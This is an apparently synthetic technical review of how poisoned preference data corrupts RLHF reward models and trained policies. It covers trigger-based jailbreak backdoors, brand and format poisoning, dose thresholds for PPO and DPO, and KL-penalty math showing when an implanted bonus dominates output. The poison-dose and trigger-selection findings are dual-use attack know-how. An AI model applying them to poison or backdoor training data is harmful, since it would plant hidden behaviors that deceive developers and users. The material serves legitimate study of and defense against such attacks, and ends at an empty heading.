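# Amplification and dilution of reward-model corruption during policy optimization

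## How does a corrupted reward reach a language model's behavior?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses is better, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Reward corruption, or poisoning, is a deliberate change to the judgments or scores that makes the reward model favor behavior its designers did not want, such as praising a particular brand or complying with dangerous requests.

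A corrupted score can harm users only by changing the language model's responses, because users never see the scores. Policy optimization, the step that adjusts the model based on the scores, may turn a slight scoring error into a recurring pattern in the responses or leave almost no trace of it.

### From preference pairs to a score

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model learns to imitate example responses. Later training starts from the resulting model, and developers keep a fixed copy of it, called the reference policy, to measure how much the model changes. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model, and the actions are whole responses.

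Next come preference pairs. Annotators, who may be people or other AI models, read a prompt x with two responses and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the practical reason for this format: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It ties the probability that an annotator prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ to the gap between their scores r:

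P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all labeled pairs:

Loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, and it falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score only indicates how a response ranks against others to the same prompt.

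That gives a simple way to describe corruption. Let S be the set of responses that show the target behavior, meaning the kind of output the corrupted reward favors. In the simplest case the corruption adds a fixed reward bonus b to every response in S and leaves the rest alone:

corrupted score = r(x, y) + b if y is in S, and r(x, y) otherwise

Suppose that under honest labels a response in S would score one point below its rival, giving it a 27% chance of winning the comparison. A two-point bonus raises that chance to 73%. In real corruption the bonus varies from prompt to prompt, but using a single number simplifies the arithmetic.

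The same formula shows why a few bad labels can have a large effect. Within a group of similar pairs that the reward model can tell apart from the rest of the data, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds in the labels. If 80 labels in 100 favor the ordinary response, the gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points. This gap does not depend on the group's share of the dataset, although the reward model needs enough examples to learn to recognize the group. An attacker can therefore mark out a small group with a trigger, a feature of the prompt or the response that activates the corrupted part of the reward, and supply nearly all the labels in that group while contributing a tiny share of the data.

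Labels can mislead a reward model even when each one reflects the labeler's actual preference, because a label records which response won but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a language model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI". An AI judge then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, the judge chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of similar test pairs.

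### From a score to a policy

Once the reward model is ready, developers look for a policy π that scores well without moving far from the reference policy π₀. For each prompt, the standard objective is

maximize: (average score of responses drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that π produces, of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy π₀ rarely gave. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β in its formulas means a weaker penalty.

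*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early demonstration of RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In the paper's experiments, labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization, but further optimization made the summaries worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. Nobody had tampered with the reward model, so deliberate corruption adds to an existing weakness.

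Research on reward corruption most often involves three methods for updating a model using reward scores. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and compares the results with a baseline from a learned value function. The difference is called the advantage, and PPO makes responses more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. PPO also clips its updates, which removes the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, on each batch of samples.

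Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematical problems, does not use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO to train a large general-purpose model.

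Best-of-n requires no training. It samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, so n replaces β in setting how strongly the score influences the output. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the selected responses and repeat the cycle.

GRPO can pass on a reward model's errors whenever it scores responses with a trained reward model, as *DeepSeekMath* did. Researchers disagree about whether to count it as a route for poisoned preferences. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) leave it out of their experiments in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* because, they say, it scores responses by checkable rules and has no learned reward model to poison. That reason applies only to runs that use such rules.

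### What an attacker controls

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish label-flip attacks, which reverse some existing judgments in the preference data, from data-injection attacks, which add new pairs and so let the attacker choose the responses as well as the labels. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a malicious annotator who writes prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, consider an outsider who slips pairs into a public dataset so that the trained model will produce favorable or unfavorable text about a chosen company or group.

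In each of these cases, the attacker's control over the reward ends when the reward model is finished. From then on, the language model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. The attacker cannot insert responses from S or intervene if the reward model gives the bonus to the wrong kind of response. If none of the sampled responses belongs to S, the bonus b has no effect on that update, however large it is. Similarly, a trigger in a prompt can affect PPO training only if prompts containing it appear there, so Rando and Tramèr assume that developers will reuse the prompts from the preference data.

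Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to the methods above, has no such gap because it trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. A poisoned pair therefore affects the policy directly. When there is a separate reward model, an attacker who can also tamper with the supervised fine-tuning data avoids the gap by teaching the language model to write responses in S before the reward model is used.

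### Measuring amplification and dilution

Measuring amplification or dilution requires comparing how often a behavior occurs. Let p be the probability that the reference policy produces the target behavior on a given prompt. Let q be the probability after optimization against the corrupted reward, and c the probability after the same optimization against a clean one. Amplification means that q is higher than both p and c. Shapira and colleagues, who study the tendency of models to agree with a user's false beliefs, use only the comparison with p, measuring how much the behavior's rate changes from the base policy to the optimized one. The comparison with c is needed because a clean reward may also make the behavior more common, in which case the corruption accounts for only part of the increase.

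Dilution occurs when the reward model clearly ranks responses in S above the alternatives on test pairs, but the trained policy shows the behavior weakly or not at all. A single training run can show both amplification and dilution, because amplification is relative to an earlier version of the policy and dilution is relative to the reward model.

Researchers measure dilution and amplification in two ways. One is to compare the share of preference data an attacker must poison to corrupt the reward model with the share needed to change the policy. A large difference counts as dilution. The other is to compare how often the target behavior occurs before and after optimization. A rise beyond what a clean reward would produce counts as amplification.

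An invented example shows how they can disagree. A company trains a cooking assistant, and an attacker poisons the preference data so that the assistant will recommend a certain brand of olive oil. The company repeats the training with different amounts of poison and gets these results:

| Poisoned share of pairs | Test pairs in which the answer naming the brand scores higher | Answers naming the brand before optimization | Answers naming the brand after optimization |
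|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 6% |
| 4% | 94% | 2% | 20% |
| 8% | 96% | 2% | 60% |

Suppose the company calls the reward model corrupted when the brand wins at least 80% of test pairs, and the policy changed when more than half of its answers name the brand. Among the amounts tested, 1% poison is enough to corrupt the reward model, but 8% is needed to change the policy. By these thresholds, optimization has diluted the corruption considerably. Yet in the run with 1% poison, the brand appears three times as often as it did before, while the clean run shows no increase, so optimization amplified the corruption in that run if the measure is how often the brand appears.

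The threshold yardstick depends on the cutoffs the researcher chooses. If the company had counted the policy as changed once 5% of answers named the brand, 1% poison would have been enough for both models, and this yardstick would have shown no dilution. The rate yardstick can make a small effect look large, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but still leaves 99 answers in 100 unaffected. The 90% in the table is also not directly comparable with the 6%, because the 90% comes from pairs that always contain an answer naming the brand, and the cooking assistant seldom writes one.

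Rando and Tramèr measured the threshold for successful poisoning and found that PPO resisted poisoning that had already broken the reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead measured how often a poisoned pattern appeared, and found that repeated best-of-n training increased it round by round in most of their tests.

The experiments differ in too many ways besides the optimization method to conclude that PPO dilutes corruption and best-of-n amplifies it. Rando and Tramèr tried to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, whereas Baumgärtner and colleagues used no trigger and wanted favorable or unfavorable mentions of a company or group. PPO can also amplify corruption, as in the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues, where it raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%.

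The language model's behavior before optimization is another complication, because both teams poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data as well as the preference data. Rando and Tramèr state that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the two stages separately and trained with PPO, flipping 5% of the preference pairs produced almost no harmful compliance, and PPO with a clean reward model removed the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data. When they poisoned both stages together, the attack succeeded on the larger models they tested but failed on the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

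## How much poisoned preference data does it take to change the trained model?

To measure how much poisoned data it takes to change a model, researchers repeat the same training with a larger poisoned share each time and check the result. Rando and Tramèr did this for both stages of RLHF, and later researchers have often compared their results with theirs.

Rando and Tramèr used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 pairs of replies, in which annotators had picked the less harmful reply in each pair. In a random share of the pairs, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful reply counted as the better one. The share ranged from 0.5% (212 pairs) to 10% (4,253 pairs). They built reward models on Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) and tested each on about 2,200 pairs, with and without the trigger. The table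 shows how often the reward model scored the less harmful reply higher.

| Poisoned share | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
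| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy without the trigger held steady, so a developer who ran only that test would not notice the poisoning. When the trigger was present, 212 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful reply more than half the time.

The reversal at 0.5% was weak, however. Even a clean reward model agrees with the annotators on only about three pairs in four, so a complete reversal would leave accuracy at about 27% rather than zero. The 7B model came close to that level at 5% poisoning, but at 0.5% it favored the harmful reply in just 57.5% of pairs. Rando and Tramèr also found that the score gaps in favor of harmful replies widened as the poisoned share grew, so the reward bonus b kept rising well past the share at which the reward model first failed the test.

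They then used PPO to train 7B and 13B language models against the 7B reward models. They generated replies to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model, removing the trigger first so that it could not affect the score. Prompts with the trigger produced harmful replies only when the poisoned share reached 5%, and the effect was stronger at 10%. The threshold was the same for both model sizes, and replies to prompts without the trigger stayed safe. Corrupting the policy therefore took about ten times the poisoned share that had corrupted the reward model.

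Running PPO for a second epoch (another pass over the prompts) lowered the threshold to 3%. So did poisoning only conversations about murder, which produced harmful replies on that topic but few on others. The two-epoch run at 3% showed the policy slightly more triggered prompts than one epoch at 5% would have, but its effect was weaker. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoned share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees.

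### What else changed along with the dose

Rando and Tramèr reused the prompts from the preference data for PPO, so raising the poisoned share both strengthened the reward model's preference for harmful replies and gave the policy more triggered prompts to train on. Either change could explain why the attack began to work at 5%, so this threshold does not isolate the effect of PPO. Separating the two would require an experiment that varies one while holding the other fixed, for example by pairing the reward model from the 0.5% run with the prompts from the 5% run.

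The poisoned pairs also entered supervised fine-tuning, so the language model had already learned from harmful replies to triggered prompts before PPO began. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the result, because models that Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on data with 5% or 10% poison, without PPO, did not comply with harmful requests in general when the trigger was present. But it may have made the result much easier to produce with PPO. Poison at this stage can be very potent. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make models mention a chosen company, politician or topic after a trigger. Poisoning the preference data raised the mention rate of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 86.4 points when the fine-tuning data was poisoned instead.

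Rando and Tramèr report that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data, but they give no threshold for that case. It is therefore safest to read the 5% threshold as applying when both stages are poisoned.

### Does the dilution come from sampling?

Because direct preference optimization (DPO) samples no responses, it offers a way to test where the tenfold gap comes from. It relies on a property of the standard objective: for every reward function there is one best policy, and that policy reveals the reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's score. The prompt term cancels, which leaves:

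DPO loss = − average of log σ( β · log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β · log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. If PPO's sampling were the only source of dilution, corrupting a DPO model should take roughly the same share of poisoned data as corrupting a reward model, about 0.5%.

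DPO needs more poisoned data than that when the attacker picks the pairs at random. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to the same Anthropic dataset with the same kind of attack. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). For Llama 2 7B, the average rating stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 at 0.5% poisoning and reached about 3.5 at 4%. The paper puts the threshold for random poisoning at 4% to 5%, the same as for PPO. With 10% poisoning and the same β, the effects on DPO and PPO were similar.

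Sampling therefore cannot fully explain the gap, much of which probably comes from the difference between ranking responses and writing them. A reward model fails the test if it scores the harmful reply even slightly higher, but a policy has to make harmful replies more likely than all the harmless ones it could write instead. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.01% and a certain refusal with probability 1%. If training makes the harmful reply a hundred times more likely, the two become equally likely, but the model still writes something else 98% of the time.

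A more recent experiment fits this explanation. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO runs with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts with a Pythia model but only 7% with a Qwen model. One possible reason given in the paper is that DPO optimizes the preference between two responses instead of directly making the preferred one likely.

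DPO was more vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the pairs carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean DPO model, then flipped the labels of the pairs on which that model most strongly preferred the honest choice. With Llama 2 7B, 0.5% of such pairs had the same effect after five epochs as 4% of random pairs; both produced a rating of 3.4. The paper's headline claim that 0.5% poison is enough comes from this result, but it depends on the model and the number of epochs. After two epochs, the rating was only 2.1. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, measured with a clean reward model, the selected 0.5% had only about half the effect of 4% random poison after five epochs. A selected 1% had nearly as much effect as 4% random poison, or more, on all three models.

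The attacker also needs access to the victim's model or a closely related one. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with either.

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it against this kind of selection, because Rando and Tramèr gained little from a similar strategy. But at low doses, that strategy had already failed in the first stage, when the reward model was trained. With 0.5% poison, the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 49.1% when the poisoned pairs were chosen for the largest difference in harmfulness, and 42.5% when they were chosen at random. The policy had not yet generated any responses, so sampling cannot have caused this difference.

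### Is there a threshold at all?

Fu and colleagues measured how the effect of poison grows instead of looking for a single cutoff. They used DPO, kept the fine-tuning data clean, and varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of the mention rate, they found, rose roughly in a straight line with the share. For Llama-3-8B and the company Tesla, the fitted line was

log f = 143.37 · r − 7.41

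where f is the fraction of triggered replies that mention Tesla, r is the poisoned share written as a fraction, and the logarithm is natural. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about four. That gives a mention rate of 0.25% at 1% poison, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%.

A curve like this has no threshold, although a researcher who required half the replies to mention Tesla would report a threshold of almost 5% poisoned data. Under Fu and colleagues' equation for this model and company, 1% poisoned data raises the mention rate only from about 0.06% to 0.25%, although they conclude that even a little poison can change behavior dramatically.

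The equation is only a rough guide at higher doses, where the rate must level off before it reaches 100%. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Trump, it gives 189% at 3% poison, but the measured increase was 86 percentage points. For Qwen-1.5-14B and mentions of Tesla, it gives too low a figure, about 6.5%, at a dose that raised the rate by 65 points.

The same dose also had very different effects depending on the model and target. In their main test, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the pairs, following earlier work by Baumgärtner and colleagues, and tested 22 models. Averaged over four targets, the mention rate rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. The trigger mattered a great deal even within one model. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla in about 6% of replies when the trigger was an ordinary closing question, and in about 97% when it was a word that stood out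 from the surrounding text.

The choice of preference-learning method mattered less. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with four variants in a separate test of poisoning meant to make Llama-2-7B's replies less helpful or more harmful. Quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO and 23 points with IPO, the most resistant variant, which limits how far training can push the two responses in a pair apart. With the other three variants, including one designed to cope with mislabeled data, it dropped by 27 to 29 points.

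### Why formatting needs so little poison

Some behaviors take far less poisoned data to instill than harmful compliance does. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied how reward models come to favor bold text and bulleted lists. They started with 71,600 preference pairs, filtered to exclude the format being tested, and added pairs whose responses were identical except that the preferred one contained the format. They then counted how often the reward model preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of this kind.

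| Share of added pairs | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The smallest dose was only about 100 pairs, and it was enough to create a clear preference for lists.

No trigger was necessary, because the reward model can recognize the pairs by their format. Zhang and colleagues had removed competing examples from the clean data, so almost every label that bore on the format came from the added pairs. An attacker who wants harmful replies to ordinary prompts has to compete with thousands of honest labels that already favor the harmless reply. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that without a trigger, even carefully selected pairs had to make up 25% of the data to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random.

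Zhang and colleagues then trained language models against a reward model with both biases, whose training data included 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs. They compared ordinary DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. Ordinary DPO used pairs that the reward model had labeled in a single round, while in iterative DPO the updated policy wrote new responses for the reward model to label in each round. PPO and iterative DPO both produced more bold text and lists than ordinary DPO. After one round on 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO was already about as biased as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

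In this case, repeated sampling strengthened the corruption. The language model already used lists and bold text at times, so some of its samples contained the formats that the reward model favored. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the PPO and iterative DPO runs at each poisoned share, so the experiment does not establish the smallest share that changes a policy. The corruption also may not account for the whole increase. In a separate DPO test that started from a model that already tended to use both formats, even the reward model without added pairs made them more common.

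### The smallest dose in theory

Several mathematical studies ask how few poisoned labels could be enough in principle. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds invented pairs to a clean dataset of n pairs, hoping to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training finds the exact optimum. For two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty, they prove that a number of poisoned pairs of the following order is sufficient:

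A · β² · (D − ε)² + B · n

D is the KL divergence between the target policy and the reference policy, ε is the permitted error, and A and B depend on the features of the data and the target.

The first term grows with β because, under a stronger penalty, the reward must change more to move the policy by the same amount. It also grows with the target's distance from the reference policy. The second term grows with the size of the clean dataset because honest labels counteract the poisoned ones. This partly justifies measuring poison as a share of the data rather than as a number of pairs. But the formula is an upper bound, so this many pairs are enough and far fewer might be. An attacker with a trigger may need far fewer, because honest pairs seldom contain the trigger.

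For DPO, Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels an attacker must flip. The proof rests on the gradient, the direction and strength with which the data push the policy's parameters during training. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which is at most 2β in their setting. To make training settle exactly at the target policy, the flips must cancel the push that the clean data would exert there. If g is the size of that push, then

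number of flips ≥ g / (2β)

Pathmanathan and colleagues found in their DPO experiments that a smaller β made the attack more effective. Yang and colleagues' remark about smaller β seems to imply that it makes the attack harder, but the two results are compatible because g also depends on β. The remark applies when g stays fixed, which is different from keeping the target policy fixed.

If 80 of 100 labels in a recognizable group favor the attacker's response, the DPO loss, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, is lowest when the odds of that response against its rival are 4^(1/β) times what they were in the reference policy. That factor is 16 when β = 0.5 and about a million when β = 0.1. Real training usually stops well before this point, but a smaller β still lets the same labels move the policy further because it weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

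Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, look for the smallest set of label flips that produces a chosen reward function. The reward model in their main analysis also uses fixed features. When there are far more preference pairs than features, many sets of flips lead to the same reward function, and the attacker can pick the smallest. Richer features therefore never reduce the number of flips the attack needs, and may increase it.

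Guarantees about DPO do not automatically apply to two-stage RLHF. Yang and colleagues give conditions under which no set of K flips can bring a DPO policy to the target. These conditions concern a fixed set of pairs, but PPO trains on responses that no annotator has compared. The reward model may score those responses wrongly even if its scores on the original pairs look sound, so a dataset that is safe for DPO could still produce a reward model that corrupts a PPO policy. Conversely, an attack that is certain to work on DPO may fail with PPO if the policy never samples the target behavior. Yang and colleagues extend their result on single flips to reward models with fixed features, but that covers only the first stage of RLHF.

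Nika and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues cover both stages but assume that the second reaches its exact optimum, so their analyses leave out the limits of sampling. Nika and colleagues also prove that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to two-stage RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference policy. This comparison is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very distant, because their lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of clean pairs and can fall below zero.

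### Why the measured doses differ

The table below sets the main experiments side by side. "Random" and "selected" describe how the attacker chose the pairs to poison.

| Study | Target behavior | Optimizer | Poisoned share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful compliance after a trigger | PPO, one epoch | 5%, random, also in fine-tuning data | Attack succeeds; it fails at 4% |
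| Rando and Tramèr | Same | PPO, two epochs | 3%, random, also in fine-tuning data | Attack succeeds, but more weakly |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Harmful compliance after a trigger | DPO | 4%, random | Harm rating of up to 3.5 out of 5 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Same | DPO, five epochs | 0.5%, selected | Harm rating of 3.4 out of 5 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Fu and colleagues | Mentions of a chosen name or topic after a trigger | DPO | 3%, random | Average rise of 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
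| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Attacker's chosen behavior | DPO | 10% | Success on 30% (Pythia) or 7% (Qwen) of test prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bold text and lists, no trigger | PPO and iterative DPO | 0.70% bold plus 1.40% lists | Both formats more common than after one round of DPO |

Some of the differences come from measurement. GPT-4 ratings, scores from a clean reward model and counts of company names have no common scale, and each study sets its own standard for success. The poisoned percentages also correspond to very different amounts of data. Three percent of Fu and colleagues' dataset is about 4,800 pairs, more than the largest amount of poisoned data Rando and Tramèr used.

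The effect of poisoned data also depends on how many honest labels contradict it, and few do when a distinctive trigger or format sets the poison apart. Rando and Tramèr found that training for more epochs made the same dose more effective, as did Pathmanathan and colleagues. But when Fu and colleagues trained the resistant Yi-1.5-9B for up to five epochs instead of one, mentions of the two names they tested still rose by less than 10 percentage points.

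Fu and colleagues suggest that the dose needed may also depend on how often the model already shows the behavior. After clean training, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 36 times in 8,552 replies and Tesla 5 times. The same dose of poison raised the rate of mentions by 86 percentage points for Trump and only 6 for Tesla. But in the same study, Qwen-1.5-14B never mentioned Starbucks after clean training, and poisoning still raised the rate by almost 98 points, more than for any other target tested on that model. DPO can produce such a jump because the poisoned pairs supply responses that mention Starbucks, whereas PPO could reinforce such a response only after the model generated one.

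Model size is a poor predictor of how much poisoned data is needed to change the trained model. Rando and Tramèr found the same threshold at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent pattern. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 family but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 family.

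## What does the KL penalty do to a response that is wrongly rewarded?

Poisoned labels determine the size of the reward bonus b, but the bonus's effect on the policy also depends on the KL penalty. For the standard objective, an exact formula gives the optimal policy under any reward. Training may not reach that policy, but the formula shows how much protection the penalty offers by itself.

### The best policy for a given reward

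Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for handling a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

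r(y) − β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging, and collecting everything that is the same for all responses into one constant, gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + constant

The last step is to exponentiate both sides and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. It scales each response's reference probability up or down by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

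*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well, by rewriting the objective as

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. Maximizing the objective therefore moves the policy toward the tilted distribution, which reflects any errors in the reward.

### How a bonus changes the odds

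Suppose that the clean reward is the same for every response and that corruption adds b to the responses in S. Each response in S then gains a factor of exp(b/β) over the rest. Z cancels when one group is divided by the other, which leaves a simple rule for the odds of the target behavior:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) · exp(b/β)

The table applies this rule to a behavior that appears in one in a thousand responses from the reference policy (p = 0.001) and earns a one-point bonus.

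| β | Factor applied to the odds | Rate at the optimum (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

The same corruption is barely noticeable at β = 0.5 but dominates the output at β = 0.1. Halving β squares the factor, so a modest change in β can determine which outcome occurs.

The target behavior makes up half of the output when

b = β · ln( (1 − p) / p )

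For p = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.69 points at β = 0.1 and 3.45 points at β = 0.5. It rises slowly as the behavior becomes rarer because it depends on the logarithm of p. At β = 0.1, a behavior that appears once in a million responses needs a bonus of 1.38 points, twice as much as one that appears once in a thousand.

Rarity offers little protection because the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the target behavior becomes rarer. A policy that always shows the behavior, but keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities within S, makes each response in S 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Its KL divergence is therefore ln(1/p), or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p = 0.001. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points, less than the one-point bonus the policy earns.

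In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derived the same threshold for any two responses and checked it in a small simulation. One group of responses had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1, but the higher-reward responses were only about 15% as likely as the others under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

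They also describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that strength, if two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 points higher, the optimal policy makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The penalty would then barely restrain even a small bonus at the optimum. However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since only the ratio b/β enters the formula. Doubling both β and every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

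### When the clean reward disfavors the behavior

Honest labels often count against the target behavior. Let d be the number of points by which the clean reward puts responses in S below the others. The bonus first has to make up this difference, so the odds change by a factor of exp((b − d)/β), and the behavior reaches half of the output when

b = d + β · ln( (1 − p) / p )

With p = 0.001, β = 0.1 and a clean disadvantage of one point, the optimum looks like this:

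| Bonus b | Which responses the corrupted reward favors | Rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Others | 1 in 22 million |
| 0.5 | Others | 1 in 148,000 |
| 1 | Neither | 1 in 1,000, as in the reference policy |
| 1.69 | S | 50% |
| 2 | S | 96% |

A half-point bonus makes the behavior about 150 times as common as it would be after clean training, but far rarer than it was before training. This does not count as amplification, which requires the rate to exceed both the clean-training rate and the pre-training rate. A bonus above one point amplifies the behavior. Between 1 and 1.69 points, the reward model ranks S first, but most of the policy's output is still other responses.

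Dilution can therefore occur even when optimization is perfect. A bonus of d is enough to reverse the reward model's ranking, but changing most of the output of a policy that seldom shows the behavior takes an additional β · ln((1 − p)/p). This may partly explain why Rando and Tramèr needed a larger share of poisoned data to change the policy than to corrupt the reward model, since the score gaps in their experiment kept widening as they added poisoned data.

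The average clean score of S can be a poor guide to d, because exponential tilting gives most weight to the best-scoring responses. Suppose that 99% of responses in S score two points below responses outside S, and the other 1% score just as well as those outside. Although the average disadvantage is almost two points, a one-point bonus at β = 0.1 would make the optimal policy show the target behavior 18% of the time. Nearly all of these responses would be the good versions, because the bad ones carry almost no weight. In the earlier cooking assistant example, the good versions would be helpful, well-written answers that also recommend the attacker's olive oil.

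The same effect can work against the attacker, because the corrupted responses compete with the best alternatives the reference policy can generate. If responses in S score the same as ordinary ones before the bonus, but 1% of the responses outside S score a point higher, the one-point bonus produces the behavior only 9% of the time instead of 96%.

The bonus multiplies the response's odds under clean optimization by exactly exp(b/β), whatever the clean scores are. The clean reward can still keep the final rate low.

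### Why a rare prompt gives no protection

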